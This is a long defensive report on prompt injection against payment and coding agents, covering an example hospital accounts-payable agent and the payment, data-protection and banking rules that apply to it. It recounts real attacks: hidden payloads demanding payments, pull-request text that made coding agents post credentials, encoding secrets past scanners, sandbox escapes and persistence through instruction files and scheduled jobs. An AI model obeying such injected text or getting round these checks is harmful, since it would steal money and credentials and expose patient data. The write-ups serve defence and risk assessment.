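To counter the Branded Whisper attack, A-VIP saves a copy of each listing as the merchant displays it. It rejects a cart if an item was not on display, a price has changed, the quantity exceeds the request, the total doesn't add up or the money would go to a different merchant. Rewording the attack doesn't help because these checks are simple comparisons. They blocked no legitimate carts in the tests.

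**Selection Whisper passes all these checks.** The cart contains a real product at its displayed price, and the checks accepted all 68 manipulated carts the researchers tried. A-VIP can only flag such carts, by comparing the chosen product with the cheapest one that meets the request and asking the user to confirm the extra cost. It flagged all 68, but a user who approves every prompt would still pay the difference. A-VIP would also miss a false claim that steers the agent between products at the same low price.

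The confirmation prompts also interrupt legitimate purchases. In 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, A-VIP asked for confirmation in all 16 that stated no budget and in none of the eight that did. Louck and colleagues present a stated budget as a way to avoid prompts without losing protection. That seems too optimistic, because if a purchase within budget needs no confirmation, a merchant can steer the agent to any product below the limit.

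AP2's own limits worked fairly well when someone filled them in. The sample agent for purchases with a user present leaves them empty, and the software treats an empty list as no violation. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent includes a payee list and a maximum amount. The researchers applied those limits to successful attacks from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 attempts to redirect payment, and the maximum rejected all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 carts with an unrequested extra item passed, because their totals had not changed.

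The hospital can copy the idea behind A-VIP without adopting AP2. Accounts departments already compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. Software could run that comparison before the harness submits a payment, and take the account number from the verified supplier file instead of the invoice. The thief's £4,180 invoice would either fail the comparison or be paid to the real manufacturer's account.

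### Mastercard's record of what the user authorised

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a scheme for purchases made through agents, records what the user authorised. Louck and colleagues classify it as proof for use after a transaction, which helps to settle disputes but does not prevent the payment. The record could still help the hospital if it has to show that a charge exceeded its instructions. It would help less with the $80 camera, where the signed record supports the merchant.

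### The $5,000 payload

In September 2026, the email security company PowerDMARC warned banks about hidden text designed to make an AI assistant carry out a fixed $5,000 transaction. The warning traces back to Forcepoint, whose researchers searched live websites for prompt injections and published ten examples in April 2026.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the $5,000 example as a comment in a web page's code, where visitors would not normally see it. The comment targeted assistants that can make payments and specified a PayPal link, the amount and the steps to complete the transfer. Another of the ten payloads tried to steer agents to a Stripe donation page.

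Sewani infers from the level of detail that the author wanted immediate payment and was not just testing. That is plausible but hard to confirm from the text alone. Some authors in the same collection were evidently playing around, since one page contained instructions to write a poem about corn and another to insert the word "cows" repeatedly.

**Neither account names a victim or reports a completed transfer.** The payload is evidence that somebody tried to get money this way, but not that any money moved. It could have succeeded only if an agent with access to a funded PayPal account visited the page, the model obeyed the text and no effective approval step blocked the payment. PowerDMARC's article repeats Forcepoint's finding, so it is not a second sighting.

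### A $6,000 loss bound and its gaps

If a company cannot rule out a fraudulent payment, it can at least estimate the most it could lose. Suppose the agent's card has a daily cap of $2,000 and the company would notice fraud within three days:

maximum loss = daily cap × days to detection = $2,000 × 3 = $6,000.

This figure is useful for deciding whether to give an agent a card. It holds only if the cap covers every payment, the company stops the agent as soon as it notices a problem, and the three-day estimate is right.

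If a daily cap resets at midnight and the fraud starts just before, the next 72 hours will touch four calendar days and allow four days' worth of payments, or $8,000. A cap over any rolling 24 hours largely avoids this. The cap must also cover every way the agent can pay. The hospital's £4,180 invoice goes through the bank portal, so a card limit would not stop it.

**A payee list keyed to names**, such as one that permits "the implant manufacturer", does not by itself ensure that the money reaches the manufacturer's account. In AP2, the record for a permitted payee holds an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, but no bank account number. If a thief changed the account number stored under an approved name in the hospital's own system, the payment would still pass a name check. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which helps, but a list keyed to verified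 account numbers is better.

**Splitting** a large payment into smaller ones defeats limits that apply only to individual payments. If the limit is $500 per payment and there is no limit on the total, 40 payments would take $20,000. AP2 has a budget limit to prevent this, but it works only if whoever checks the mandates keeps a running total of what the agent has spent.

Payments can also be split between payees. According to the documentation of the payment company Dakota, each payee has a separate budget unless the customer sets an overall ceiling, so every new payee adds to what the agent can spend. With ten payees at $2,000 a day each, the three-day maximum rises from $6,000 to $60,000. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee.

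A company may notice the fraud before it can stop the agent. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol* criticises AP2's lists of approved agents because removing a compromised agent means updating every payment processor's list by hand. BIAN, a banking standards body, is promoting its own addition to AP2, so it has a reason to stress this weakness. Even so, any delay raises the bound, which is $10,000 if the company notices after three days and needs two more to cut off access.

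**Changed bank details** distort the estimate most because the payments look routine. If the hospital learns of the fraud only when the manufacturer asks for its money 30 days later, a cap of $2,000 a day allows a loss of $60,000. Payments that clerks make from an altered supplier file add to the loss without counting towards the agent's cap. The hospital should hold the first payment to any changed account until someone has confirmed the change by phone.

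## Terminal access

An agent with a terminal can do anything the terminal's operating-system account permits, so the hospital's agent might be able to rewrite the reconciliation script it is supposed to run. An email tool can only send email, which limits what a fooled agent can do with it. An administrator could list the email tool's possible actions in an afternoon, but would have to audit the whole account to do the same for the terminal.

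Engineers call the program that interprets these commands a shell, and "shell access" means permission to give it commands.

### Three routes from text to execution

The simplest attack is to trick the agent into running a command. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a July 2026 attempt on GitHub, where outsiders can file bug reports ("issues"). An ordinary-looking report about Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, contained a hidden comment addressed to the agent that checks the project for duplicate reports. The comment described a made-up maintenance mode and told the agent to copy the project's access token to a place where a later step might publish it.

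An agent can also **install or open the attacker's code** while doing what looks like routine work. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) reports a demonstration in which an agent downloaded a project that contained no malicious code. The project's software failed on first use and displayed a recommended setup command. To fix the error, the agent ran the command, which downloaded and started the attacker's program. This gave the attacker a live session with the developer's privileges.

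Sometimes opening a folder is enough to run malicious code, because some editors and coding agents read configuration files that can start programs. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that planted itself in seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Plugins carry a similar risk. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) reports that four major coding agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it.

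The third route is **decoding**. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that encode their text so that filters miss it but the agent can still act on it. An agent may write and run a small program to decode such text. Manus ran a test email's code while doing this.

Even an agent without a terminal can cause code to run if other software inserts its output into a command. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) found an official GitHub template that had a model summarise each new issue and then pasted the summary into a shell command. Whoever wrote the issue could influence the command through the summary. The same mistake makes SQL injection possible, and programmers can fix it the same way, by passing the summary as data rather than as part of the command.

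### How a terminal undoes other limits

Suppose the hospital's harness lets the agent email only verified suppliers and pay only verified accounts. A thief then persuades the agent, by email, to run a terminal command.

1. The harness applies its email and payment rules to calls to those two tools. A terminal command is a different kind of call, so the rules don't apply to it.
2. The command runs under an operating-system account and can read whatever that account can read.
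3. If the harness runs under the same account, that probably includes the mailbox token and the bank login.
4. The command can use those credentials to contact the mail server or the bank directly.
5. The server receives a valid credential and accepts the request.

The harness kept both credentials out of the model's context, but that doesn't help if a command can find them on the machine.

The argument fails if the server enforces the limit itself. A bank that rejects unverified payees will reject them whichever program sends the request. The same is true of a mail server that checks recipients, provided no command can edit the supplier file. Keeping credentials in a separate process that the shell cannot reach would also make the argument fail at step 3. But a shell with open internet access could still send patient records to the thief without using the mailbox.

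Administrators are most likely to doubt step 3, since the credentials may be in obscure places. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials. Its researchers gave an agent ordinary shell tools and a simulated code repository containing nine planted credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of them. It started looking within 13 seconds, even when the request didn't mention credentials. It also recovered a key that had been deleted in the next revision, because the project's history still held a copy. The agent came from a framework built for break-in tests, which may have made it more likely to search. The model declined to use the credentials it found.

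Ordinary software also leaves credentials in unexpected places. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on coding agents in real GitHub projects created for the purpose. The standard step for downloading a project's code also wrote an access token to a settings file, where the agent could read it. Turning this off with a one-line change reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six, and the agent could still do all five of its legitimate test tasks.

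A simulated terminal can easily miss such leaks. Isbarov and colleagues compared AgentDojo's simulation with live results and found that the simulation missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked live, partly because its shell had no such file to read. The hospital should test its agent on a copy of the real machine, with dummy credentials in place of the real ones.

### Three coding agents that revealed secrets

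Many software projects have an agent that reads each new issue or pull request (a proposed change to the code). In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack on three such agents, which he named "Comment and Control". His account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), reports these effects:

- **Claude Code Security Review** read a malicious pull-request title, ran commands and posted the project's credentials as a "security finding".
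- **Gemini CLI Action** read a malicious issue title and comments, and posted its own Google key in public.
- **GitHub Copilot Agent** read hidden text in an issue and put four credentials into a pull request. A project member first had to assign the issue to Copilot, but saw only the harmless part.

Copilot's three extra protections all failed. GitHub had removed credentials from the shell's settings, but the shell could read them from other running programs. A scanner looked for credentials in their usual form and missed these because the agent had encoded them. A firewall blocked unapproved sites but had to allow GitHub, where the attacker could collect the encoded credentials. The EchoLeak attack also sent data out through an approved destination.

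These were demonstrations, and all three companies confirmed them. Anthropic rated the flaw in its tool 9.4 out of 10 for severity but said the tool was not designed to withstand prompt injection. GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation.

Sandboxing the shell does not protect credentials that another tool can read from outside the sandbox. Microsoft (2026) found this weakness in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which could run shell commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed. The file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, and Microsoft's researchers used it to obtain the Anthropic key. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files six days after the report. A hospital that isolates its agent's terminal should also check where the agent's file-reading tool runs.

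### Lists of permitted commands

An obvious objection is that the hospital could simply restrict which commands the terminal accepts.

A list of forbidden commands offers weaker protection than a list of permitted ones. After Guan's report, Anthropic blocked the one command he had used to read other programs' settings, but Guan points out that another standard command gives the same information. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he did not attempt a full bypass after the fix.

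Guan instead recommends allowing only listed commands. This is much better, but many permitted programs can start other programs. A package installer may run scripts that come with the package, and Python runs whatever file the agent gives it. The harness approves the first command but may not detect what follows. In the Mozilla demonstration, the agent ran an ordinary setup command. Mozilla's researchers recommend that coding agents show what a command will execute, but this is difficult when the harmful part is downloaded only after the command starts.

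Permitted programs can also do harm without launching another program. GitGuardian's agent found the planted credentials with a version control tool and a text search tool, both of which most coding agents need.

Restricting an agent's tools still blocks some attacks. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, all nine attacks succeeded without restrictions and five succeeded with them. The restrictions blocked every attack that stole credentials through the shell, but they also prevented the agent from doing one of its five legitimate tasks, which needed a shell. The five remaining attacks didn't need a terminal. Four made the agent overlook a flaw in the code it was reviewing, and the fifth ran up the project's bill for using the model.

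The objection therefore holds if the list of permitted commands is short enough. The hospital could permit only the reconciliation script, with an invoice number as its only input, and stop the agent from editing the script. An attacker could then do very little with the script. This replaces the terminal with a single-purpose tool, which is probably the right choice for accounts payable. It would not work for a coding agent that has to write and run new programs, because permission to run its own programs is close to permission to run anything.

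### From a bug report to a software release

The case of the coding assistant Cline shows how far an attacker might get from a single shell. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's developers set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. The agent had a shell, and any GitHub user could trigger it by filing an issue.

Cline's developers had limited the agent's permissions, so it could read the project's code but not change it. However, the agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published test versions every night. An attacker who took over the agent's shell could plant files in the cache, and the publishing job would later run them. That job held the credentials for releasing the nightly versions. Khan's *Clinejection* reports that the same credentials could also publish the main product.

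Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after getting no response. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but its staff deleted the wrong credential while replacing the exposed ones. On 17 February, someone used the credential they had missed to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, the agent from the LivePI tests. That version stayed available for about eight hours. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

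The damage was small because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker changed nothing else. Rizwan does not say who the attacker was or how they got the credential, so prompt injection is the likely but unproven cause. He concludes that giving a model a shell while it reads outsiders' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". That is slightly too strong, since a model sometimes refuses malicious instructions, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding what the shell should be able to reach.

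Nine months later, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described a similar chain of weaknesses at OpenAI. The exploit started with prompt injection in the agent that labels issues for Codex, then escaped a sandbox and used a shared cache to reach the Codex package.

Attackers can also publish malicious packages and wait for a coding assistant to add them to a project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that a malicious package was added to an autonomous trading agent's code in a February 2026 commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author. The package looked like a validation tool but stole credentials and gave the attackers access to cryptocurrency wallets. The co-author label does not show whether the model or a person chose the package. ReversingLabs,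 the security company that found the package, thinks attackers increasingly design such packages so that AI assistants will select them.

### How often attackers try this on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from 2026, for hidden text aimed at AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. The most common goal was stealing secrets, with 19 cases. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project.

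The team then replayed the attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, or about eight. When the team first removed hidden comments from the text, no attack succeeded. This precaution is easy to take and resembles Barracuda's advice to strip hidden text from email.

The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed an attack written openly in an issue's title, like Guan's against Claude. Security researchers were probably behind some of the 43 attacks, since six sent their data to services that researchers favour. The rate is also a weak guide to the hospital's supplier mailbox, because nearly half of the attacks targeted well-known technology companies' projects.

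### What remains after the session ends

A terminal session can leave behind things that act again later, such as injected text in the agent's memory. Brodt and colleagues also describe instructions for an agent to wait for an ordinary remark from the user before acting. A terminal adds several more durable hiding places.

**Instruction files** are notes that a coding agent loads at the start of each session, such as a project's house rules. Agents treat them as orders from their owner. Isbarov and colleagues tested an instruction telling Gemini to reveal a key. The instruction failed in all five runs when placed in a pull request description, but succeeded in all five when placed in an instruction file. Two attacks through instruction files both worked on seven of nine models, and both failed on the other two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A malicious instruction file that becomes part of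 the project can influence every later session.

**Scheduled jobs** are commands that the operating system runs at set times. An attacker who creates one no longer needs the agent, so deleting the email, clearing the agent's memory or changing the model will not stop the job. Later versions of the malicious package in the trading agent had a similar effect because they installed login keys that let the attackers return.

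Agents may also leave notes for each other. Nakibly and Babo found 1,519 hidden markers that projects used to coordinate their own agents, and 47 of the markers recorded an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type a similar marker. The team saw no attack that copied a real marker, and did not test whether the agents check who wrote a marker.

If an attacker has run a command on the hospital's machine, the safest response is to rebuild the machine, including the agent's instruction files and memory, from a clean copy made before the attack. The hospital should also replace every credential the account could read and confirm that the old ones no longer work. When Cline's staff checked a management page, it showed no active credentials, but the exposed one still worked.

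## What regulation requires of an agent's design

Most of the rules that apply to an accounts-payable agent were written before such agents existed and do not mention prompt injection. Under these rules, the hospital has the same duties whether a clerk or a language model does the work. Five of these duties affect the agent's design: limiting access to data, authorising payments, keeping records, reporting incidents and taking responsibility for suppliers.

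In this example, the hospital group treats patients in Britain, the EU and the US, so it has to comply with several sets of laws. A financial firm with a similar agent would have to follow the rules for banks and brokers. Those rules don't apply to the hospital group, but they affect what its bank will accept.

| Duty | Main binding rules | What it implies for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to data | HIPAA, GDPR, PCI DSS | The agent has its own account, and its tools return only what the task needs |
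| Authorise payments | EU strong customer authentication; Article 4A of the US Uniform Commercial Code | Each approval covers an exact amount and payee, and the bank enforces the limits |
| Record and supervise | HIPAA audit controls; FINRA and SEC rules for brokers | Software outside the model logs every tool call, and someone reviews the logs |
| Report incidents | HIPAA, GDPR, DORA | Staff can stop the agent quickly and work out what data left and when |
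| Answer for suppliers | HIPAA, GDPR, DORA | Contracts guarantee access to logs, prompt notice of incidents and warning of model changes |

The last column is an interpretation, because most of these rules set a goal and leave the design to the company.

### Limiting access to data

HIPAA is the US law that protects patient records. Its Security Rule requires a hospital to allow only the people and "software programs" it has authorized to access systems that hold electronic patient data. An agent is a software program, so the hospital has to decide what the agent may see. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user, but the identifier can't distinguish the agent from a clerk if the agent uses the clerk's login.

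HIPAA's Privacy Rule adds the minimum necessary standard, under which the hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit patient data to what the purpose requires. The standard does not apply when a hospital sends records to another provider for treatment, but it does apply to paying bills. The hospital's reconciliation script would be hard to defend because it prints patients' names when "match" or "no match" would be enough.

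The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart have a similar principle, data minimisation. They also require organisations to build data protection into a system's design and default settings, and to provide security appropriate to the risk. None of these laws specifies a defence against prompt injection. But after several years of published attacks, a hospital could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect an attack.

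PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, binds companies by contract. It matters here if the hospital takes card payments from patients and the agent's terminal can reach the card data. Version 4.0.1 requires least privilege for the accounts that software uses. If a person could also log in to one of those accounts, its password must not be hard-coded in scripts or configuration files. The hospital's reconciliation script reads its database password from a configuration file. Companies must not keep a card's security code after the payment goes through, so the code should never enter the agent's context, where a log or memory might preserve it.

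HIPAA's security requirements may become stricter. Some of the Security Rule's detailed specifications are "addressable", which means a hospital can use a reasonable alternative if it documents why. In January 2025, the US health department proposed making nearly all of them mandatory. A hospital designing an agent now should check the status of that proposal and preferably build to the stricter version.

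### Authorising payments

In the EU, someone who starts an electronic payment normally has to pass strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of different kinds, such as a password and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee, and generate a code that works only for that amount and payee. Britain adopted the same system while it was an EU member.

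This protects well against a thief who alters a payment after the payer has approved it, but much less against one who supplied the account number in the first place. If the hospital's agent copies the number from a false invoice into the bank portal, the code will correctly match the thief's account. A clerk who sees the approval screen could catch the fraud only by comparing the number with the supplier file.

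Payment authentication rules assume a person is present. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* points out that it is unclear whether a bank should authenticate the customer or the authority given to the agent. A customer might authenticate once, while setting up the agent, or let it reuse a token from an earlier authentication. The customer could also put payees on a trusted list, so that later payments to them need no authentication.

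The trusted list probably suits the hospital best, because the hospital pays mostly the same suppliers and a person must authenticate to add a new one to the list. But EU rules also exempt some dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure, so the hospital's bank may use a different procedure.

The harness needs its own check on each payment. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that software which checks permissions only at start-up may keep acting on outdated ones. In their example, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool that a customer-support agent uses. The agent continues to rely on its stored authorisation, which gives the attacker access to account functions that should have required a fresh check.

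American law leaves more to the contract between a business and its bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, covers most business transfers. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure, such as codes or call-backs, for verifying payment orders. The customer can also give the bank written instructions that restrict which orders it may accept. The hospital should use such instructions to limit the agent's payments to verified accounts, partly because the restriction affects who bears a loss.

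### Who pays for an injected payment

If the agent pays the thief's £4,180 invoice with the hospital's real login and the bank follows its procedures exactly, the hospital will probably bear the loss unless someone can recover the money from the thief.

Under Article 4A, an order can bind a customer who never authorised it if the security procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank shows that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions. The hospital could still shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order did not come, even indirectly, from someone it had entrusted with payments or someone who had gained access to its payment systems. That would be difficult here because a thief who steers the hospital's own agent looks a lot like someone who has gained access, though a court could disagree.

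Article 4A has two more rules that can hurt the hospital. If the name and account number on an order belong to different people, the bank can generally rely on the number unless it knows about the mismatch. If the hospital rejects a reasonable procedure the bank offers, such as a second approver, and agrees in writing to a weaker one, the law may treat the weaker one as reasonable. A finance director who turns off the second approval so the agent can work faster could give up the hospital's best argument against the bank.

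Under European law, a bank must normally refund a payment that the payer did not consent to, but a payer who was tricked into consenting has much less protection. A clerk who is fooled by a thief has still consented, but if the thief fools an agent, the hospital could argue that nobody consented. The bank could reply that the hospital had chosen to express its consent through that login. The bank's argument seems stronger, but Solicitors Journal reports that there is no specific guidance on liability in such cases.

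Businesses can also agree to waive some of the European protections, so the hospital should check its bank contract for such waivers. Britain's compulsory reimbursement scheme for people tricked into making bank transfers would not help the hospital, since it covers only individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

The hospital's contract with its bank may not allow an agent to log in. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reports that some banks are restricting how agents use customers' credentials or rewriting customer agreements to cover agents. If the hospital broke its contract's terms on agents, its claim would be weaker. US consumers have separate protection under Regulation E, but the firm notes that giving an agent access does not by itself determine whether a disputed transfer was authorised.

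Britain may clarify its rules on payments made by agents. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) reports that the Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, found that the payments rulebook assumes a human approves each transaction. In July 2026, the Treasury promised a consultation covering legal liability when agents make payments. GoCardless, a payments company that wants to serve agents, stands to gain from clearer rules.

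### Keeping records and supervising the agent

HIPAA requires hospitals to "record and examine" activity in systems that contain electronic patient data, so they must review the logs as well as keep them. The harness should write the log, because an attacker can influence what the model reports, as EchoLeak showed.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires each firm under Rule 3110 to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. A brokerage firm should treat emails its AI agent sends to clients like any other emails it sends.

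FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms might apply the existing rules by storing prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model they used and when. For agents, it suggests that firms consider how to monitor access to systems and data, track actions, and restrict what an agent does. It warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user intended to give, and that decisions made over many steps can be hard to trace.

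These are suggestions, mostly worded as things firms "may wish to consider". *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later FINRA blog post by Ruppert on the kinds of agents brokers are exploring, states that it creates no new requirements. But Rule 3110 is binding, and a firm that could not reconstruct why its agent moved a client's money would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable.

### Can a log hold too much?

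After a suspected attack, investigators need the agent's context, which is the fullest record of its work. At the hospital, the context would contain suppliers' emails, bank details and the names of patients whose operations the script looked up. A complete log could become a second store of patient records with weaker protection than the original.

Detailed logging can conflict with data minimisation. GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data for security, but only as much as it needs and for as long as it needs it. HIPAA does not prohibit detailed logs, but a log containing patient data needs the same protection as the original records. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a new framework from a US bank supervisor in which prompts, outputs and logs count as new data that a bank may need to govern.

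The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by collecting less. If the script returns only "match", the patients' names never enter the context or the log. For the rest, the hospital could keep two logs:

- **An action log**, kept for years, would record each tool call with its time, the agent's identity, the invoice number, the payee, the amount and the source of the text the agent had read.
- **A content log**, kept for a shorter time, would hold the full context. Only investigators could open it, and the hospital would suspend deletion if it suspected an attack.

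How long the hospital should keep the content log depends on how long fraud takes to surface. If an unpaid supplier takes 30 days to complain, a 30-day log will already be deleting the evidence. Ninety days would be safer, and the hospital should write down why it needs that long.

A US broker with European clients has less freedom to choose how long it keeps data, because SEC rules might require it to keep an email for three years. GDPR recognises legal obligations as a reason to keep data only if they come from EU or member-state law, so the broker would need another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. The conflict is usually manageable, but managing it takes more work than keeping every log indefinitely.

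### Reporting incidents

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Hospitals, insurers and some others | A breach of unsecured patient data | Patients within 60 days of discovery; the government at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people |
| GDPR | Any organisation in charge of personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware |
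| NIS2 | Many EU hospitals and other essential services | A significant incident | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later |
| DORA | EU financial firms | A major technology incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; an update within 72 hours of that notice; a final report within a month of the update |
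| US bank notification rule | Banks | An incident that seriously disrupts the bank, or probably will | The bank's regulator within 36 hours of deciding that the incident qualifies |

NIS2 is the EU's cybersecurity directive, and DORA is its Digital Operational Resilience Act for finance. The deadlines are maximums; HIPAA, for example, also prohibits unreasonable delay within the 60 days. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

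Prompt injection makes these deadlines harder to meet because an attacker doesn't have to break into the system. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) warns that an agent could disclose customer data or make an unauthorised payment while conventional security monitoring detects no intrusion. The hospital may not be able to excuse a late report by saying that it didn't notice the breach, because HIPAA's 60 days run from when it knew or would have known with reasonable diligence.

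A blocked email is a harder case. Suppose a false invoice tricks the agent into addressing an email containing patients' names to a thief, but the mail server rejects it because the thief's address is not in the supplier file.

HIPAA's definition of a security incident includes attempts, so the hospital must respond to this one and document it. The attempt is probably not a breach that requires notifying patients, since the thief received nothing. But improper use of patient data inside a hospital can also be a breach, and the agent looked up patients for a false invoice. HIPAA presumes that an improper use is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital has to consider what the data was, who used or received it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. It could probably meet that standard here,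 but it should write the assessment down.

Under GDPR, too, an attempt that failed completely does not count as a personal data breach, because a breach requires actual loss, alteration, disclosure or access. If the agent's access was improper, the hospital might have a minor internal breach to record but probably not to report. NIS2 allows hospitals to report near misses voluntarily.

These answers hold only if the block worked. Before closing the case, the hospital should check whether the agent sent the names out another way, through an earlier message, a web request or a command. It should also keep the blocked message, because it can't assess the risk without knowing which patients the message named.

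British banks might have to report more AI incidents. Legal 500 reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, confirmed in an October 2026 speech that the regulator's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. However, Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the guidance published with the speech creates no new regulatory expectations. It is unclear how serious a near miss must be before a firm has to report it. An agent's attempt to send out 500 clients' records would more plausibly qualify than a strange email draft.

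### Answering for suppliers

If an outside supplier hosts the model for a hospital's agent and receives patient data, HIPAA generally makes that supplier a business associate. The hospital must have a contract that limits how the supplier uses the data and requires it to report security incidents, including attempted ones. The supplier may therefore have to report even an injection that it blocks inside its own product. GDPR requires a similar contract, and a supplier that discovers a personal data breach must notify its customer without undue delay.

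DORA sets out contract terms for financial firms in more detail. A firm must keep a register of its technology suppliers, and its contracts for important functions must cover matters such as audits, help during incidents and an orderly exit. The firm remains fully responsible for its compliance.

Standard supplier checks may miss agents. National Law Review points out that an existing supplier can add AI features, change the underlying model or connect its own agents to a bank's systems while the old contract stays in place. A hospital that checked its email provider in 2023 may find that the service now includes an assistant that reads every message. If that assistant has a flaw like EchoLeak, the provider may be the only one able to fix it.

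A contract can help the hospital recover its losses, but it will not stop an attack. Software suppliers often cap their liability, so the hospital should compare the cap with the largest payment the agent can make and the cost of notifying patients.

### The supervisors' guidance of 2026

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The title comes from the term that a recent executive order tells US agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The framework covers generative AI and agents, which bank regulators had left out of their guidance on model risk that April.

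The framework bases risk on what an agent can do and the consequences of failure. The OCC (2026) explains that a simple agent that starts transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Crowell & Moring sets out the four risk levels, which the OCC calls tiers and presents as illustrations:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; large effect on money or customers | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions |
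| 2: High | Acts directly, or strongly influences decisions, while a person monitors it | Messages to customers that an agent initiates; code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must review; reversible; little sensitive data | Document summaries for credit memos; assisted research |
| 4: Low | No direct action and no exposure to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general code assistance |

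A bank would probably have to place an agent like the hospital's in Tier 1, because the agent makes payments with nobody watching. Using a model more resistant to prompt injection would not change the tier. If the agent only prepared payments for a clerk and its script returned no names, it would look more like Tier 3. Code assistance appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, so an agent's permissions matter more than the product's label.

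Crowell & Moring reports that examiners may treat activity outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. For example, a prompt injection in an email might make a bank's agent pay a genuine invoice a month early. The bank would lose almost nothing, but an outsider would have controlled its agent. To detect this, the bank needs a written statement of what the agent may do and a log of its actions to compare with it. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that testing an agent once may not be enough, because updates to the model or its prompts can change the agent's behaviour.

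The framework is not binding, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under standards that took effect on 2 November, an OCC examiner can require a bank to fix a problem through a formal "matter requiring attention" only if the bank has broken a banking-related law or followed an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk, so departing from the framework is not enough on its own. Ignoring the framework would still be unwise, because it shows where examiners will look and an agent's failure could break binding laws.

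The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, took a similar approach. Its June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offered a menu of 12 practices for firms to apply in proportion to their size and the risk of each use. The FSB said the practices were not an international standard.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October, with stronger recommendations on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB dropped a suggestion to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents do not reason like humans. This change was sensible because firms are used to trusting employees more as they gain experience, but an agent with a good record can still follow instructions in a malicious email. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need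 to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's capabilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts, so a company should review the agent's permissions whenever this happens.

According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the June draft also recommended least privilege for agents and their sub-agents, with permissions that software can change or revoke in real time based on behaviour and context.

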